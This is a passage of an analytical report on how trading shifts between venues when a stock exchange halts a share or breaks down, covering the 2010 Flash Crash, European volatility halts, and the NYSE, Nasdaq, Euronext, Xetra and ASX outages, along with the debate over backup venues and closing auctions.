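| Nasdaq | 1,482,761 (25.9%) | 2,052,647 (28.8%) | +38% |
| NYSE Arca | 886,899 (15.5%) | 1,110,765 (15.6%) | +25% |
| BATS | 988,252 (17.3%) | 1,177,318 (16.5%) | +19% |
| Off-exchange venues | 1,287,489 (22.5%) | 1,101,252 (15.4%) | −14% |

The NYSE's share of all trades rose partly because off-exchange venues lost trades, which raises the exchanges' percentages even if nothing else changes. But the NYSE also gained share from other exchanges, going from 15.1% to 17.2% of trades made on exchanges.

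These counts include thousands of securities that the NYSE did not trade, so a change in which securities people traded could have changed its share. Boulton, Braga-Alves and Kulchania (2014), in *The Flash Crash*, avoided this problem by looking only at NYSE-listed companies. They matched each of 29 companies that had some trades cancelled by Nasdaq or NYSE Arca with a company of similar size, share price, turnover and volatility that had none. The NYSE's share of trades rose from 23.2% on 5 May to 28.5% on 6 May for the companies with cancelled trades, and from 23.4% to 28.9% for the others.

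Most of that increase came in the afternoon. Just before 1:00 the NYSE handled 26.6% of trades in the shares that later had cancellations and 22.3% in the matched shares. By 2:20 the figures were 28.0% and 26.0%, and just before the close they were 35.6% and 40.0%. The two groups moved similarly, which is a further sign that the NYSE did not lose unusual amounts of business in the worst-affected shares.

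The venues that lost trading were mainly dealers who normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings. Boulton and colleagues suggest that these dealers chose to send the orders to exchanges instead. Much of that afternoon's migration was therefore from private dealers to the public exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, which kept slowing down. This shift probably made conditions on the exchanges harder, because sell orders that a dealer would usually have filled now competed for the remaining bids. Leibowitz told the Senate Banking Committee of a newspaper report that two of the major dealers had system problems at the time, which may explain some of the shift.

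It is less certain why the NYSE gained more than its rivals, but Boulton and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that the NYSE's designated market makers, who had a duty to maintain a market, may have kept buying when high-frequency traders stopped. The other is that the NYSE's quotes may have reached the public data feed late, as the market data firm Nanex argued. In a falling market, a late bid looks better than current bids elsewhere, so it attracts sellers. Consistent with this, sellers started a growing proportion of trades on the NYSE shortly before the crash. Neither explanation accounts for why the NYSE's share was above 30% for both groups of companies on the morning of 7 May and stayed high for several days, after the emergency was over.

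The rise rules out a large net outflow from the NYSE, but traders may still have left during LRPs. The studies use 20-minute intervals, and most LRPs lasted seconds. Every seller in a stock could have gone elsewhere for 15 seconds and returned when automatic trading restarted, and the NYSE's market share for the interval would hardly have changed. Noll's testimony that routers bypassed the NYSE is therefore compatible with Leibowitz's figures. Estimating the leakage rate would require comparing trading volumes on each venue during each LRP with volumes at similar moments without one.

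### Self-help against NYSE Arca

Investigators also considered whether orders had left NYSE Arca. Nasdaq declared self-help against Arca at 2:36:59 and Nasdaq's smaller exchange in Boston did so at 2:38:40, which meant that both stopped routing orders there. Noll also told the Senate Banking Committee that the Chicago Board Options Exchange had declared self-help at 2:30. BATS did so after the indices had reached their lows. The exchanges disagreed about the reason. Noll described a communication fault at Arca, while Leibowitz insisted that all its systems and links were working and that he still did not know why Nasdaq had acted. He added that BATS had merely sent orders at prices outside Arca's permitted range, and that a quick call between the two exchanges settled the matter.

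Self-help affects only orders that pass through the exchange declaring it, so a broker could still trade against Arca's bids by sending an order straight there. The declarations looked suspicious because the first came minutes before the fall and most of the securities with cancelled trades were listed on Arca. But the CFTC and SEC staffs knew of no broker that had declared self-help before the indices hit bottom, and the traders whom Berman and his colleagues interviewed generally had no trouble because they used their own routers to reach each exchange.

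The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs found that NYSE Arca handled 14.7% of trading volume before other exchanges declared self-help against it and 15.4% afterwards. Self-help is therefore unlikely to have deprived the market of much liquidity. But these figures are averages across thousands of securities, so they could hide a loss of orders in the funds that Arca listed.

The pattern among those funds suggests another cause. Arca was the main listing exchange for nearly all ETFs, whatever they held, so losing access to it should have hurt all kinds of fund. But bond funds generally escaped severe falls, though fewer people may have been trying to sell them, while funds that held shares in large and medium-sized companies were the most likely to have trades cancelled. Leibowitz's simpler explanation was that dealers, who keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, could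 not work out that value for a few minutes. A dealer who did not know whether Procter & Gamble was worth $39 or $56 could not safely bid for a fund that owned it.

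## What happens elsewhere when one exchange halts a volatile share

The New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns on 6 May 2010 mostly lasted seconds and came during a crash that hit every venue, so it is hard to tell how they affected trading elsewhere. Halts in single shares on more ordinary days give clearer evidence. Many European exchanges halt a share when its price moves too far, while other venues continue trading it. Researchers who studied several thousand of these halts found that trading on the open venues nearly stopped. The evidence from the United States is older and more mixed. One study found that trading on other venues fell during a halt, and another found that it rose.

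### Halts in German shares

Shares in large German companies trade mainly on Xetra, the electronic trading system of the Frankfurt exchange operator Deutsche Börse. When a share's price crosses a limit, Xetra stops continuous trading and collects orders for an auction. Collecting orders takes two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds, during which Xetra shows traders the price at which the orders collected so far would trade. Xetra does not publish the limits that trigger a halt, which makes it harder for traders to rush to trade just before one.

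Clapham and colleagues studied 2,337 of these halts between January 2011 and September 2015, in the 30 companies of the DAX, Germany's leading share index. Three alternative venues, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats, kept trading during the halts. Together with Xetra, they handled about 99% of the trading in these shares on displayed order books. None of the three had halts of its own, but each rejected individual orders priced far from the market.

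| Average per halt | 15 minutes before | During the halt | 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per minute, Xetra | €630,000 | €220,000 | €740,000 |
| Volume per minute, alternative venues | €320,000 | €40,000 | €350,000 |
| Spread, alternative venues | 0.10% | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| Depth, alternative venues | €290,000 | €50,000 | €250,000 |

Volume fell by 64% on Xetra and by 86% on the alternative venues, where the spread roughly quadrupled and depth fell by 82%. The fall in depth is partly a result of the wider spread, because the study counts only orders within 0.1% of the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. With a spread of 0.41%, even the best bid is about 0.2% below the midpoint, so it is not counted. More orders may have remained on the alternative venues than the depth figure suggests, but at worse prices.

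Traders seem to have postponed most of their trades. If the average halt lasted two and a quarter minutes, Xetra traded about €0.9 million less during the halt than at its earlier pace, then about €1.65 million more over the next 15 minutes. The alternative venues traded about €0.6 million less, then about €0.45 million more. Some of the later trading was probably a response to whatever caused the halt, so these figures may overstate how much trading was postponed.

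### A negative leakage rate

During the German halts, trading fell by €410,000 a minute on Xetra and by €280,000 a minute on the other venues. The leakage rate is therefore −0.28 ÷ 0.41, or about −0.7, which means that trading elsewhere fell by almost €70 for every €100 lost on Xetra.

All of Xetra's volume during a halt comes from the auction that ends it, and until then nobody trades on Xetra. One could therefore count its whole €630,000 a minute of continuous trading as lost, which brings the rate closer to zero. The choice of comparison period matters too, because trading picks up shortly before a halt and is heavier still just after it. The paper's figures give these rates:

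| Comparison | Xetra's loss per minute | Change elsewhere per minute | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes before | €410,000 | −€280,000 | −0.68 |
| 5 minutes before | €610,000 | −€360,000 | −0.59 |
| 5 minutes after | €800,000 | −€380,000 | −0.48 |
| 15 minutes before, leaving out the auction | €630,000 | −€280,000 | −0.44 |

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without the halt. The rate could be positive only if, without the halt, the alternative venues would have traded less than €40,000 a minute (an eighth of their earlier pace) while the price was moving sharply. That is very unlikely, so we can be confident that the rate is negative, though its size is uncertain.

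Some trading may have migrated even though the rate was negative. Trading on the alternative venues fell from 51 trades a minute to about eight during the halts, and a few of the remaining trades may have come from people who would normally have used Xetra. The data also leave out trades arranged directly with dealers, which make up a significant part of European trading.

Xetra's average share of trading rose from 66% before the halts to 79% during them because the second figure includes the auction's volume. Until the auction executed, all trading took place on the alternative venues, but there was very little of it.

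### Fragmentation and fast trading

Clapham and colleagues also looked for the conditions under which trading shifted most towards Xetra. They measured how widely trading was spread with the formula

effective number of venues = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares).

Dividing one by the sum of the venues' squared market shares measures how widely trading is spread. Four equal venues would give 4, and a single venue would give 1. Before the halts, the average market shares were 66%, 22%, 7% and 5%, which gives 2.03. During the halts, they were 79%, 15%, 3% and 3%, which gives 1.54. Regressions then related the size of this drop to features of each stock and halt.

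The drop in effective venues was larger for shares whose trading was usually more spread out. Each extra effective venue in normal times was associated with a further drop of 0.39 to 0.51. The paper takes this as a sign that the main market matters more as trading fragments, but part of the result is arithmetic. If one share normally has 2.5 effective venues and another has 2.0, and a halt brings both down to 1.5, the first has the larger drop even though trading in both is now equally concentrated. The trend over time is better evidence. Xetra's share of trading in the minutes around halts fell from 64% in 2011 to 58% in 2015, yet its share during halts was above the 79% average in 2014 and 2015.

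More high-frequency trading was also associated with a larger shift. The authors could not identify high-frequency firms directly, so they used the number of orders per trade as a proxy, since these firms cancel many orders for each one that executes. The association was statistically significant in three of the four versions of the regression. It fits the authors' view that such firms pull back when they cannot trade on the main market. High-frequency firms accounted for 30% to 49% of trades in European markets but only 3% of trades in auctions, according to regulators' figures cited in the paper.

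The shift towards Xetra was smaller on days when halts hit many companies. The authors suggest that traders find news about the whole market easier to judge than a sudden move in one share. The alternative venues may also have a better independent guide to prices on such days, because index futures and other shares respond to the same news. The effect is modest. Twenty more halted companies were associated with a drop about 0.12 smaller, compared with an average drop of roughly 0.5.

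### London and the rest of the European Union

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator, found much the same in London. Its *Catching a falling knife* (2017), which the trade news site Markets Media (2017) reprinted, covers 51 halts on the London Stock Exchange between January 2014 and June 2015. Each halt followed a sharp fall in the share price of a large or medium-sized company and led to a five-minute auction. Trading on other displayed venues largely stopped, and prices there did not move abnormally. Trading in dark pools effectively stopped because the London Stock Exchange was no longer contributing to the prices they rely on.

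The FCA could also see who was trading. Large investment banks tended to wait for the auction and then traded heavily. The little trading left on other venues came mostly from high-frequency firms on Chi-X. This complicates the German explanation. If fast traders were the last to leave, their withdrawal cannot fully explain the drop in trading, because the banks and their customers had left too.

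Staff at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, conducted a wider study. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) collected halts from 20 European venues between April and December 2016. Their comparison across venues includes 2,181 halts on a share's main market. They write that the alternative venues had a "hidden" halt in these cases. Continuous trading was still available there, but the typical spread widened from 0.4% just before the halt to 1.1% during it, and traders cancelled more orders than they placed.

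Trading around each halt was measured in 11 windows of equal length: the halt itself, five windows before it and five after. If trading on an alternative venue were spread evenly over this time, each window would contain about 9% of it. The halt window's typical share of trading was 9 percentage points below that of the window just before, and 6 points below those of the earlier windows. This result fits the near-disappearance of trading in Frankfurt and London, and covers countries with quite different rules for halts.

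Waiting for the auction made sense if its price was informative, and some evidence suggests that it was. Zimmermann (2014), in *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*, examined about 1,800 Xetra halts from 2009 to 2012 and found that they resolved 36% of the uncertainty about the price, on average. Guillaumie and colleagues applied a similar method to their European sample. They measured how far the price after a halt differed from what its earlier movement would have predicted, and estimated that the auction had already captured 34% of that difference, compared with 12% for the auctions that some exchanges hold every midday. An investor who traded elsewhere during a halt gave up the chance to learn from the auction price and trade at it.

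### When a smaller venue halts

Some alternative venues in Europe also have their own halts. Guillaumie and colleagues recorded 1,328 cases in which a smaller venue halted a share while its main market stayed open. These cases are a useful check on the explanation because they come from the same year and group of countries.

| | Main market halts: effect on alternative venues | Alternative venue halts: effect on the main market |
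|---|---|---|
| Spread | Rises from 0.4% to 1.1% | Almost unchanged |
| Volatility | Falls by about 70% | Rises slightly |
| Share of turnover, compared with just before | Falls by 9 points | No clear change |
| Share of turnover, compared with earlier windows | Falls by 6 points | Rises by about 1 point |

New orders on the main market rose by 28% while the smaller venue was halted, and the paper concludes that investors moved there. Some probably did, but 28% is a large increase for a big market to get from a small one. The event that caused the halt probably increased activity everywhere, which would also explain why turnover was higher than in the earlier windows but no higher than just before the halt.

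Trading on the smaller venues almost stopped without the main market, which itself worked normally without the smaller venue. This suggests that traders avoid a market that stays open during a halt only if it has lost the source of its prices and most of the people to trade with.

### Two studies of US halts

According to Clapham and colleagues, Fabozzi and Ma (1988) were the first to measure how a halt affects other venues. They studied the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded NYSE shares off the exchange, during NYSE halts. Volume in this market declined, as it later did on the German alternative venues. But its prices became significantly more volatile, whereas measured volatility on the German venues fell.

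Fabozzi and Ma did not think this justified making the dealers halt as well. Prices still followed a random walk, so past changes did not help to predict the next one, and left no opportunities for arbitrage. This suggests that the dealers' prices had no obvious, exploitable errors. It is weaker evidence of what it cost an investor who had to sell, because an unpredictable price can still come with a very wide spread.

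The clearest evidence of migration comes from mornings when the NYSE opened a share late because buy and sell orders were far out of balance. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011) studied these delays in *When a halt is not a halt*, using data that Guillaumie and colleagues date to 2002 to 2005. Other venues were already trading the shares, and Clapham and colleagues report that volume there increased significantly.

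This outside trading helped establish a price. On electronic communications networks, buy and sell orders became more balanced during the delay, and new orders gathered around the price at which the NYSE eventually opened. Trading conditions after the opening were also better. However, trading costs and volatility away from the NYSE were both extremely high during the delay.

One would expect this combination of useful prices and high costs if many of the early traders had private information and market makers suspected it.

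### Why the US and European results differ

Traders in both groups of studies could wait for an auction, because the NYSE also collected orders during its halts. *Order Flow and Liquidity around NYSE Trading Halts* (Corwin and Lipson, 2000) found that traders submitted and cancelled significantly more orders during a halt than usual. Many of the limit orders in the book at the reopening had arrived while trading was stopped, and the reopening price was a good guide to later prices. US traders therefore had good reason to wait too, yet trading elsewhere still increased during the delayed openings.

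The decade does not explain much either. High-frequency trading strengthened the German pattern, but Fabozzi and Ma found lower volume elsewhere in the 1980s, before it existed. Clapham and colleagues also describe an earlier German study by Gomber and three co-authors (2013), which used data from 2009, when Xetra faced much less competition. Gomber and colleagues found no migration to the largest alternative venue and concluded that traders pull back when the main market stops providing prices.

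The NYSE was more dominant than Xetra, so if market share decided the matter, outside trading should have been weaker in the United States than in Germany. The NYSE handled 79% of the trading in its own listings in January 2005, towards the end of the period that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, while Xetra handled about 66% before the German halts.

Differences in routing rules are also an unlikely cause. The US order protection rule, Rule 611, dates from 2005, so it cannot explain what traders did in 2002. Under the earlier rules, a share that had not opened on the NYSE had no NYSE price to protect, but that would not have given anyone a reason to trade elsewhere at a high cost.

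The length of the halt may better explain why trading moves to other venues in some cases and not others. Traders could expect an auction within about two and a half minutes in Frankfurt and within five in London. A delayed opening lasts until the exchange finds a price that balances buyers and sellers, so traders cannot be sure how long they will wait. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) shows that other venues gained large amounts of volume in the most extreme US case, the NYSE outage of 8 July 2015, when trading stopped for 3 hours and 38 minutes. That outage was a technical failure affecting every share on the exchange, so length was not the only difference.

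European data could directly test whether the length of a halt affects how much trading moves elsewhere. Halts lasted about four minutes on average at most of the venues that Guillaumie and colleagues studied, but ten minutes in Milan and twelve in Brussels. Individual halts in Milan lasted from five to 50 minutes. If traders don't move because they are willing to wait, alternative venues should stay more active during the longest halts. The published comparison across venues combines halts of all lengths, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

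Time of day may matter even more. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only openings, while the three main European studies left out halts close to the opening. Clapham and colleagues removed 248 such halts, the FCA excluded those shortly after the opening auction, and Guillaumie and colleagues dropped the first 15 minutes of trading, when halts were most common.

A halt during the trading day removes a price that traders on other venues were using a moment earlier. Before the opening, the main market's last price is from the previous day, and traders on other venues have to find their own price whether or not the opening is late. Investors may also have overnight news to act on. Both differences make trading more likely to move to other venues at the opening, so the US and European results may both be correct for the kind of halt each study examined.

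News, rather than the NYSE's delayed openings, may also explain the US increase. The NYSE delays an opening when orders are badly out of balance, which often happens after important news, and that news alone could have raised trading on other venues. The European result is less likely to have this problem, because volatility should also have raised trading on the alternative venues there, but trading on them fell.

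The time of day therefore seems the most likely reason for the disagreement, followed by the length of the halt. Delayed openings happen in the morning and have no fixed end, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes. A study of European halts in the first minutes of the trading day, grouped by length, would help to separate the two.

### Trading in related shares

Traders who cannot or do not want to trade a halted share may trade shares in a similar company instead. On 22 November 2016, false news about the earnings of Vinci, a large French construction company, sent its share price down 19% in seven minutes. The price recovered over the next six minutes. Euronext, the Paris exchange, halted the share three times in those 13 minutes, according to Guillaumie and colleagues.

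Eiffage, another French construction company, had nothing to do with the false news, and its shares kept trading. Their price fell by about 3%, and their trading volume rose while Vinci was halted. The paper suggests that speculators were using Eiffage to bet on the price at which Vinci would reopen. Some investors may also have believed that bad news about Vinci was bad for Eiffage. A leakage rate based only on trading in Vinci would not include this activity.

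Studies that cover more halts have found different effects on related shares. Guillaumie and colleagues summarise research by Cui and Gozluklu (2016), who found that US halts can pass higher volume and volatility on to shares still trading. Guillaumie and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Brugler and Linton, who concluded that London halts help stop poor trading conditions from spreading.

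The effect of a halt is hard to separate from the effect of the news behind it. Brugler and Linton compared halts with near misses, in which a price came within one percentage point of the limit but did not cross it. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues later used London data, again comparing conditions in other shares with a case without a halt. Comparing against cases without a halt is a stronger design than comparing the minutes before and after one.

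### Whether venues need to halt together

Clapham and colleagues conclude that European venues do not need to coordinate their halts because traders already do so voluntarily. For short halts in the middle of the day, the evidence supports much of this. Volume on the alternative venues had already fallen to 14% of its usual level, so forcing them to stop would have removed only what was left. The added cost to those who traded there also seems small. They traded about €90,000 per halt, or €210 million over all 2,337 halts, and the wider spread would have cost them about an extra 0.15% of that, or roughly €330,000 in almost five years. Traders with large orders would have paid more than the spread.

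But an average over thousands of halts could hide trades at absurd prices like those of 6 May 2010. The volatility figures are only partly reassuring. Clapham and colleagues calculated volatility from trades, and a venue with few trades can look calm because its price is seldom updated. Guillaumie and colleagues used quotes instead and also found a large fall in volatility, but quotes can also make a venue look calm if nobody updates them.

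The alternative venues in Germany also had a safeguard. They rejected orders far from current prices, which made it harder for a seller to hit a bid of one cent while Xetra was halted. The study therefore covers venues that limited extreme orders but did not coordinate halts. It does not show what would happen during a halt on one exchange if the others had no such limits.

The most severe episodes are also underrepresented. Clapham and colleagues excluded 240 halts that came too close to another halt, and the FCA excluded those that followed news about the company. Guillaumie and colleagues left repeated halts out of their main analysis. On 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, 658 of the 1,250 halts in their sample came within ten minutes of another halt in the same share. They examined that day separately and reported no market-wide problem, but they compared conditions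 before and after the halts, so they did not test whether orders moved during them.

Traders' willingness to wait also depends on their agreeing which market sets the price, as both Clapham and colleagues and Guillaumie and colleagues state. If trading spread out so far that no venue had that role, the other venues would still have their own prices when one halted, and traders would have less reason to wait. Xetra's share of trading in DAX companies fell from 69% to 61.5% during the German study without any sign of this, so the point at which it might happen is unknown.

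Making every venue halt has drawbacks too. In the delayed openings that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, it would have spared some investors very expensive trades, but it would also have prevented trading that helped the NYSE open at a sensible price. In the middle of the day in Europe, trading on the alternative venues was less useful because prices there mostly followed the main market. The case for a coordinated halt is weakest when traders are already waiting for trading to resume. It is stronger when a halt is long or comes at the opening, because more traders may move to other venues, but the trading it would prevent is then also more likely to be useful.

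## What happens elsewhere when an exchange breaks down

Technical breakdowns show the effect of closing one venue more clearly than volatility halts do, because price moves rarely cause breakdowns. IOSCO's *Market Outages* (2024), a survey by the international body of securities regulators, covers 42 breakdowns at listing exchanges between 2018 and 2022. Most came from software faults, such as a failed update, and one came from a false fire alarm. The evidence is imperfect because one breakdown came from a surge of messages that overloaded the system, and such surges are more likely when prices are moving.

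A breakdown could also stop traders from trading elsewhere, because they may not know which of their orders have executed or when the exchange will reopen.

### New York, 8 July 2015

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped trading in every security at 11:32 a.m. on 8 July 2015 and reopened at 3:10 p.m., 50 minutes before the close. Other venues stayed open throughout the 3 hours and 38 minutes. The SEC found that $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed shares changed hands that day, well within the daily range of $65 billion to $126 billion from January to July.

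That comparison is weaker evidence of migration than it looks. Suppose the NYSE normally handled a quarter of the trading in these shares, as it did in 2009, and trading ran at an even pace. The suspension covered 56% of the trading day, so if the NYSE's business had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere, the day's total would have fallen by about 14%. In that case, the total without the suspension would have been about $101 billion, which is also within the range.

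Two other findings are more convincing. Volume rose unusually sharply on other exchanges, and a normal share of the day's trading took place during the suspension, so most traders did not wait for the NYSE to reopen. The SEC concluded that they had moved to other venues. The leakage rate was clearly positive and may have been close to 1, but the published figures are too imprecise to calculate it.

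Nasdaq gained the most trading, although BATS had a larger percentage increase. Greenwich Associates, a financial research firm, found that volume on 8 July was 18% higher at BATS and 14% higher at Nasdaq than the average for the days before and after. NYSE Arca gained the least of the major exchanges, perhaps because some brokers feared that the fault would spread to another exchange in the same group. Dark pools and dealers kept roughly their usual share of trading, which Greenwich Associates took as a sign that brokers' routers replaced one exchange with similar ones.

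Migration kept volume up, but trading became more expensive. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average spread on NYSE-listed shares rose 47%, from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Inside depth, the dollar value of orders at the best bid and best offer, fell 20%, from $87,659 to $69,712. Nasdaq-listed shares traded through the same news that day, but their average spread rose less than 2% and their depth fell 3%, so the suspension probably caused most of the change in NYSE-listed shares.

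Small and large companies had different problems:

| NYSE-listed companies | Average spread, 11:24 | Average spread, 11:43 | Inside depth during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 30% | 41.9 basis points | 63.2 basis points | Rose for most of it |
| Middle 40% | 11.4 basis points | 15.6 basis points | Fell, then recovered by 12:30 |
| Largest 30% | 4.50 basis points | 5.97 basis points | Stayed low throughout |

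The effect of losing the NYSE depended on how often it alone offered the best price. For the most heavily traded tenth of its shares, it did so for less than 3% of the day in early 2015. Other exchanges usually offered the same price, so losing the NYSE removed many of the waiting orders but changed the spread little. For the least traded 30%, the NYSE alone offered the best price for 10% to 25% of the day. Without it, other exchanges supplied as much depth as before, but at worse prices.

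Measuring the cost as half the spread, an investor buying $100,000 of a typical small company's shares paid about $107 more than before the suspension. For a large company the extra cost was about $7, although a bigger order might have used up the reduced depth and cost more.

The NYSE's share of trading stayed low for the 50 minutes after the exchange reopened, but by the next day it was slightly higher than before the breakdown. The share had also been unusually low on the morning of the breakdown, so some traders may have been avoiding the exchange, or having trouble reaching it, before it stopped.

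In a smaller breakdown in May 2016, a software fault halted trading in 199 stocks on the NYSE for about three hours, but they again kept trading on other exchanges and off-exchange venues, according to Markets Media's *NYSE-Nasdaq ‘Backup’ Plan Parsed* (2016).

### When a shared data feed fails

Less than two years before the NYSE suspension, a breakdown at Nasdaq stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares on every US venue. The fault was in the Securities Information Processor, which Nasdaq ran to produce the public data feed for those shares.

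Nasdaq traced its trading disruption on 22 August 2013 to NYSE Arca repeatedly connecting and disconnecting, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*. Nasdaq's chief executive, Bob Greifeld, accepted that a bug in its own software had then stopped the backup from taking over, City AM reported in *Nasdaq blames software bug for its three-hour trading shutdown*.

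Nasdaq declared a regulatory halt on every venue to protect the market while the feed was down. TechCentral.ie's *Nasdaq “connectivity issue” causes trading problems* reported that the halt lasted from 12:14 p.m. until after 3:10 p.m. Engineers repaired the feed within 30 minutes. Nasdaq said in *NASDAQ OMX Issues Statement on the Securities Industry Processor* (Mondo Visione, 2013) that it spent the rest of the halt arranging an orderly restart with other exchanges, regulators and traders.

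Traders could not legally move to another venue, so it is unclear from this event whether they would have. The halt showed that having many venues offers little protection if they all depend on one system. It also affected the options market, where the exchange MIAX stopped trading options on Nasdaq-listed shares but kept trading those on NYSE-listed shares, according to its *Technical Alert* (2013).

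Traders do not seem to have switched to NYSE-listed shares, which had a separate data feed. Volume in those shares also dwindled, according to a news report copied in Infowarrior's *Nasdaq Shutdown Brings Half of Stock Market to Standstill*. Traders feared that losing access to so many shares would leave them with positions they could not sell or offset.

A more recent fault was less disruptive because a backup in another city still worked. On 15 October 2026 a network problem in New Jersey affected both the primary and secondary feeds of Nasdaq's own market data. Nasdaq told customers to use its Chicago feeds, KSL reported in *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. Nasdaq fixed the problem within three hours and said trading was unaffected, according to 鲍's *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常*.

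### Europe in 2020

Germany's main market, Xetra, broke down for almost three hours on 1 July 2020. On 19 October that year, a fault stopped trading for about three hours at Euronext, which runs the main markets in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal and Ireland. Alternative venues such as Cboe Europe and Turquoise worked normally during both outages.

*Building resilience in EU equity markets*, a paper by the market-making firm Optiver, compares trading on the days of the Xetra and Euronext outages with trading on nearby dates. Xetra's market share for the day hardly changed, and Euronext's fell less than expected for an exchange closed for nearly half the day. Trading in the affected companies fell across all venues.

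These figures imply a negative leakage rate. Suppose a main market normally handles 60% of trading in its listed companies and the other venues handle 40%. If its share is still 60% over a day with a long breakdown, the other venues must have lost €40 of trading for every €60 lost on the main market, a rate of about −0.67. That is close to the rate during Xetra's much shorter volatility halts.

Trading was quiet across Europe on both days, which explains part of the fall in volume. But volume fell more for companies listed on the exchange that broke down than for others, so the breakdowns probably reduced it further.

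Traders disagree about how completely trading stops on other venues when a main exchange breaks down. Stéphane Marie-Françoise of the fund manager Unigestion told McDowell (2020), in *Blackout 2020*, that shares kept trading on other venues during the Euronext breakdown, but at lower volumes. Richard Worrell of Janus Henderson, another fund manager, told McDowell that when a European main market closes, all other trading seems to stop too. A study of the Euronext breakdown, summarised in Finadium's *Research dives into Euronext market outage as case study for reforms*, supports Worrell's view. It used trading data and interviews with investment firms, and concluded that essentially all trading ceased.

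### Australia, November 2020

The Australian exchange, ASX, closed at 10:24 a.m. on 16 November 2020, less than half an hour after opening, and did not reopen that day. A software update had made the exchange broadcast wrong prices. Its competitor Chi-X stayed open until the usual time.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2021) found that almost no trading moved to other venues after ASX closed. Only A$14 million of shares traded after the closure, including A$7.5 million on Chi-X, compared with about A$10 billion on a normal day. Spreads on Chi-X were around 20 times their usual level, and many shares had no bids or no offers for most of the day.

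Panic does not explain this. Share index futures traded about as much as usual, and their prices were slightly less volatile than in the previous week. Almost all the later trades on Chi-X were close to the last ASX price.

Some of the firms that supplied most of the liquidity on Chi-X cancelled their orders on every venue as soon as they saw serious technical trouble. A few considered returning when they learned that the fault affected only ASX, but decided against it because so few orders were arriving from investors. Many investors wanted to trade, but their brokers could not send orders to Chi-X because most brokers' systems needed ASX to be open. Changing those systems would have taken until the next day.

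Existing orders also made it hard to move trading to Chi-X. ASX locked its order book with about 356,000 orders in it, and brokers could not copy those orders to Chi-X without risking trading twice. Some brokers also had no confirmation of that morning's trades, so they did not know what they owned. ASX waited until 2:58 p.m. to announce that it would stay closed, which left little more than an hour of trading on Chi-X.

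An ASX breakdown in 2016 had already exposed these problems to brokers. ASIC found that some brokers were not members of Chi-X, and that most of those with suitable systems were reluctant to change their router settings during the day, according to iTnews' *ASIC blasts continued dependence on ASX and its systems*. ASIC recommended improvements and expected more trading to continue in the next breakdown, but this did not happen in 2020.

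A smaller failure in the same week had a different result. From 18 to 23 November, with its main order book open again, ASX disabled Centre Point, a service that matches orders privately at better prices than those on display. About a third of Centre Point's usual trading moved to private matching on Chi-X. Australian brokers therefore moved some of their business within days of failing to do so. This time, the main market was still setting prices and they had time to adjust their systems.

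### Why the United States was different

These breakdowns show that neither a long halt nor one near the opening is enough to make traders move, though the previous section suggested that either may make them more willing to. Xetra and Euronext were closed for nearly as long as the NYSE, and ASX was closed for longer. ASX also stopped soon after its opening, while the NYSE stopped late in the morning.

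A better explanation is that traders in New York could still get a price they trusted. The NYSE offered the best price in the shares it listed for more than 70% of an average day in 2015, but Nasdaq did so for more than 60% and Arca for more than 50%. According to Optiver, many European trading programs, by contrast, take their prices from the main market and cannot work without it.

US brokers were also already connected to the other exchanges. The order protection rule left them little choice but to connect to all of them. If the SEC rescinds the rule, as it has proposed, some brokers may drop connections they seldom use, and less trading might then move to other exchanges in a future breakdown than in 2015.

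Expectations probably strengthen both patterns. Optiver says that European brokers and market makers program their systems to stop when the main market does because trading elsewhere has dried up in the past, which ensures that it dries up again. US firms expect trading to continue on other venues, and the events of 2015 gave them no reason to change that expectation.

### What a backup venue needs

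A trusted price is the hardest requirement to meet. IOSCO found that more trading moved in countries with a consolidated tape, a public data feed like the one in the United States. Some regulators in its survey thought a tape might help trading continue. FESE (2024), the association of European exchanges, argued in its response to IOSCO's draft that past breakdowns did not support this.

FESE's members benefit from keeping trading on their own exchanges, but the objection has some merit. A tape can only collect prices that somebody is quoting, and in Australia nobody was quoting prices for many shares. The United States also had the order protection rule and well-connected venues, so IOSCO's comparison cannot show how much the tape contributed. A shared feed can also fail, as it did in the 2013 Nasdaq stop. A tape would probably help most where several venues already quote competitive prices.

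Investors also need a closing price. Funds use it to value their holdings, and many contracts settle against it. Euronext reopened on the afternoon of its 2020 breakdown, but its closing auction failed. The exchange declared all trades after 5:30 p.m. invalid and told members to discard the closing prices it had sent them, according to its *Key Trading Information for 20th October 2020* (2020). Unigestion had to complete some of its cancelled trades the next day. The NYSE avoided this problem in 2015 by reopening before the close.

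The NYSE and Nasdaq later proposed that another exchange run the closing auction if the listing exchange could not fix a fault by 3 p.m. For example, Arca would run Nasdaq's auction. IOSCO reports that some US exchanges now have such procedures.

FESE opposes naming a backup exchange because most alternative venues in Europe take their prices from the main market. Australian firms gave ASIC mixed views, and many warned that few brokers would use a backup auction in an emergency unless they also used it at other times. Plato Partnership's *Managing Market Outages*, a set of proposed industry standards, recommends a simpler solution if trading has already begun, which is to use the last price before the breakdown. But nobody can trade at that price once the exchange has stopped. Global Trading's *Markets without makers* reports that the trading executive Natan Tiefenbrun prefers an average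 of prices on the remaining venues over the last 15 to 30 minutes of trading. Investors could trade at or near that average, but only if those venues were busy enough to make it sensible.

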